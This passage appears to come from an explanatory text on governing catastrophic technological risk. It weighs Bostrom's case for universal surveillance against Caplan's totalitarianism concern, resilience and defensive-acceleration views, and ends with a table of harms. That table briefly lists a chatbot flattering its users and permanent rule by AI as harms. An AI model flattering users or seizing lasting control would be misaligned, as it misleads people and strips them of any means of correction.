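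Competition may explain why steering succeeds in some cases and fails in others. A Dutch city lost little to its neighbours by slowing its traffic, but a country might lose much more by slowing its AI companies. Dafoe's argument about military and economic rivalry is therefore a stronger challenge to steering than Ellul's.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance and world government

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His reasoning then runs roughly as follows:

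1. Some people want to cause mass destruction whatever happens to them. If there were one in every million, there would be about 8,000 in a world of eight billion.
2. The threat of punishment wouldn't stop them, because they don't care about being caught.
3. Reducing their number would help surprisingly little. Bostrom suggests that halving it might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, since a few people might be enough.
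4. Secrecy would fail because other scientists would make the same discovery, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world.
5. The police would therefore have to stop every attempt before it succeeded, which means watching everyone.

As an illustration, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everybody wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous recording to AI software, which alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if this cost about $140 a person each year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of the world economy.

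Surveillance within countries would not be enough if one government refused to carry it out, or if governments themselves were the danger. Bostrom therefore considers an institution that could compel states to cooperate. This could be a world government, or one country strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

He also cautions against waiting until the danger is obvious, because reliable surveillance would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might allow only weeks. The superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they never removed the danger.

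Bostrom says his argument counts in favour of such powers, but he leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it. One of these is that fanatics or a selfish elite could take control of a world government and might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

*The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, argues that a world government could make totalitarianism last longer. Past totalitarian states weakened partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and because people could see that other countries lived better. A world government would have no richer neighbours, and better surveillance could help it find doubters before they gained influence. Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

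Suppose that worldwide surveillance would cut the chance of devastation over the next century from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but add a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. The total chance of disaster would fall from 10 to about 6 per cent. But devastation in Bostrom's sense could leave most people alive, and they might recover, whereas nobody would recover from a permanent tyranny. Anyone who considers such a tyranny at least twice as bad as devastation should reject surveillance on these numbers.

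The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, which would make the first risk smaller. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

Bostrom would limit surveillance to preventing acts that almost everyone condemns. But a camera that can detect bomb-making can also detect an opposition meeting, so the limit would last only as long as the people in charge respected it.

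### Resilience and defensive technology

Other writers would rather make society better at withstanding harm than give anyone so much power. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted *anticipation*, preventing dangers, with *resilience*, the ability to recover from them. Anticipation works well against dangers people can predict. When they can't, he thought, the money they spend guarding against the wrong danger won't be available when the real one arrives. He also argued that banning everything risky prevents people from making the small mistakes that teach them how to avoid large ones.

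Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a similar policy in *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to fund research on AI's risks, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents and help defenders to use AI. They oppose trying to limit powerful models to a few organizations. They argue that the limits would be hard to enforce, and that if most of society relied on a few companies' models, a single fault could do damage everywhere. This is Sagan's concern about common-mode errors, applied to a whole economy.

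In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that people should choose which technologies to speed up. His approach, *defensive acceleration* (d/acc), favours inventions that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. He also prefers defences that don't require a central authority, such as an air filter in a school, which protects pupils without anyone having to watch them.

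Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He pointed out that this can help even if people eventually invent all of these technologies, because it matters whether the vaccine arrives before the virus. But some defences may remain much harder to build than the weapons they are meant to stop, and there may never be a reliable one against nuclear weapons. It can also be hard to tell which inventions are defensive. For example, software that finds security flaws helps attackers if they use it before defenders do.

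Buterin later came to support central control as a last resort. In a 2025 sequel, he suggested that if liability rules were not enough, governments should prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. His position is closer to Amodei's than the word "acceleration" implies.

### When is recovery enough?

These approaches are easier to compare for particular harms than in general. Recovery is a reasonable plan when the damage is limited and people notice it soon and can still repair it.

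| Harm | Is recovery enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that flatters its users | Usually | The company can restore an earlier version |
| A stock market crash lasting minutes | Usually | Exchanges can cancel trades and change their rules |
| A cyberattack on hospitals | Only in part | Separate backups can restore the records, but not patients who have died |
| Damage to the ozone layer or climate | Only if people act early | The damage grows slowly, but lasts for decades or longer |
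| An engineered disease that could kill billions | No | One release could spread faster than any treatment |
| Permanent rule by a tyrant or by AI | No | The people who would correct it no longer can |

Bostrom makes a similar distinction. He says governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter much if a few escape, because dangerous pollution takes time to build up. But governments would need to catch every person with an unstoppable disease.

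Prevention can sometimes work without watching everyone. Most people who want artificial DNA order it, and Bostrom suggests restricting its manufacture to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy the equipment. Biologists took a comparable step in the 1970s, when they paused some of the first experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had worked out safety rules. They could do this because they were a small group and depended on public money. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts the pause as a possible success, but says the scientists may only have been lucky.

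A harm from AI can change position in the table. Recovery from a flawed model becomes less likely once people have downloaded it, or once hospitals and power companies can no longer operate without it.

A mistaken control may also be hard to reverse, so Collingridge's advice about technologies applies to the rules that govern them too. A licensing rule can expire after three years unless a legislature renews it, and courts can strike it down in the meantime. Nobody has explained how people could reliably switch off a worldwide surveillance system against its operators' wishes.
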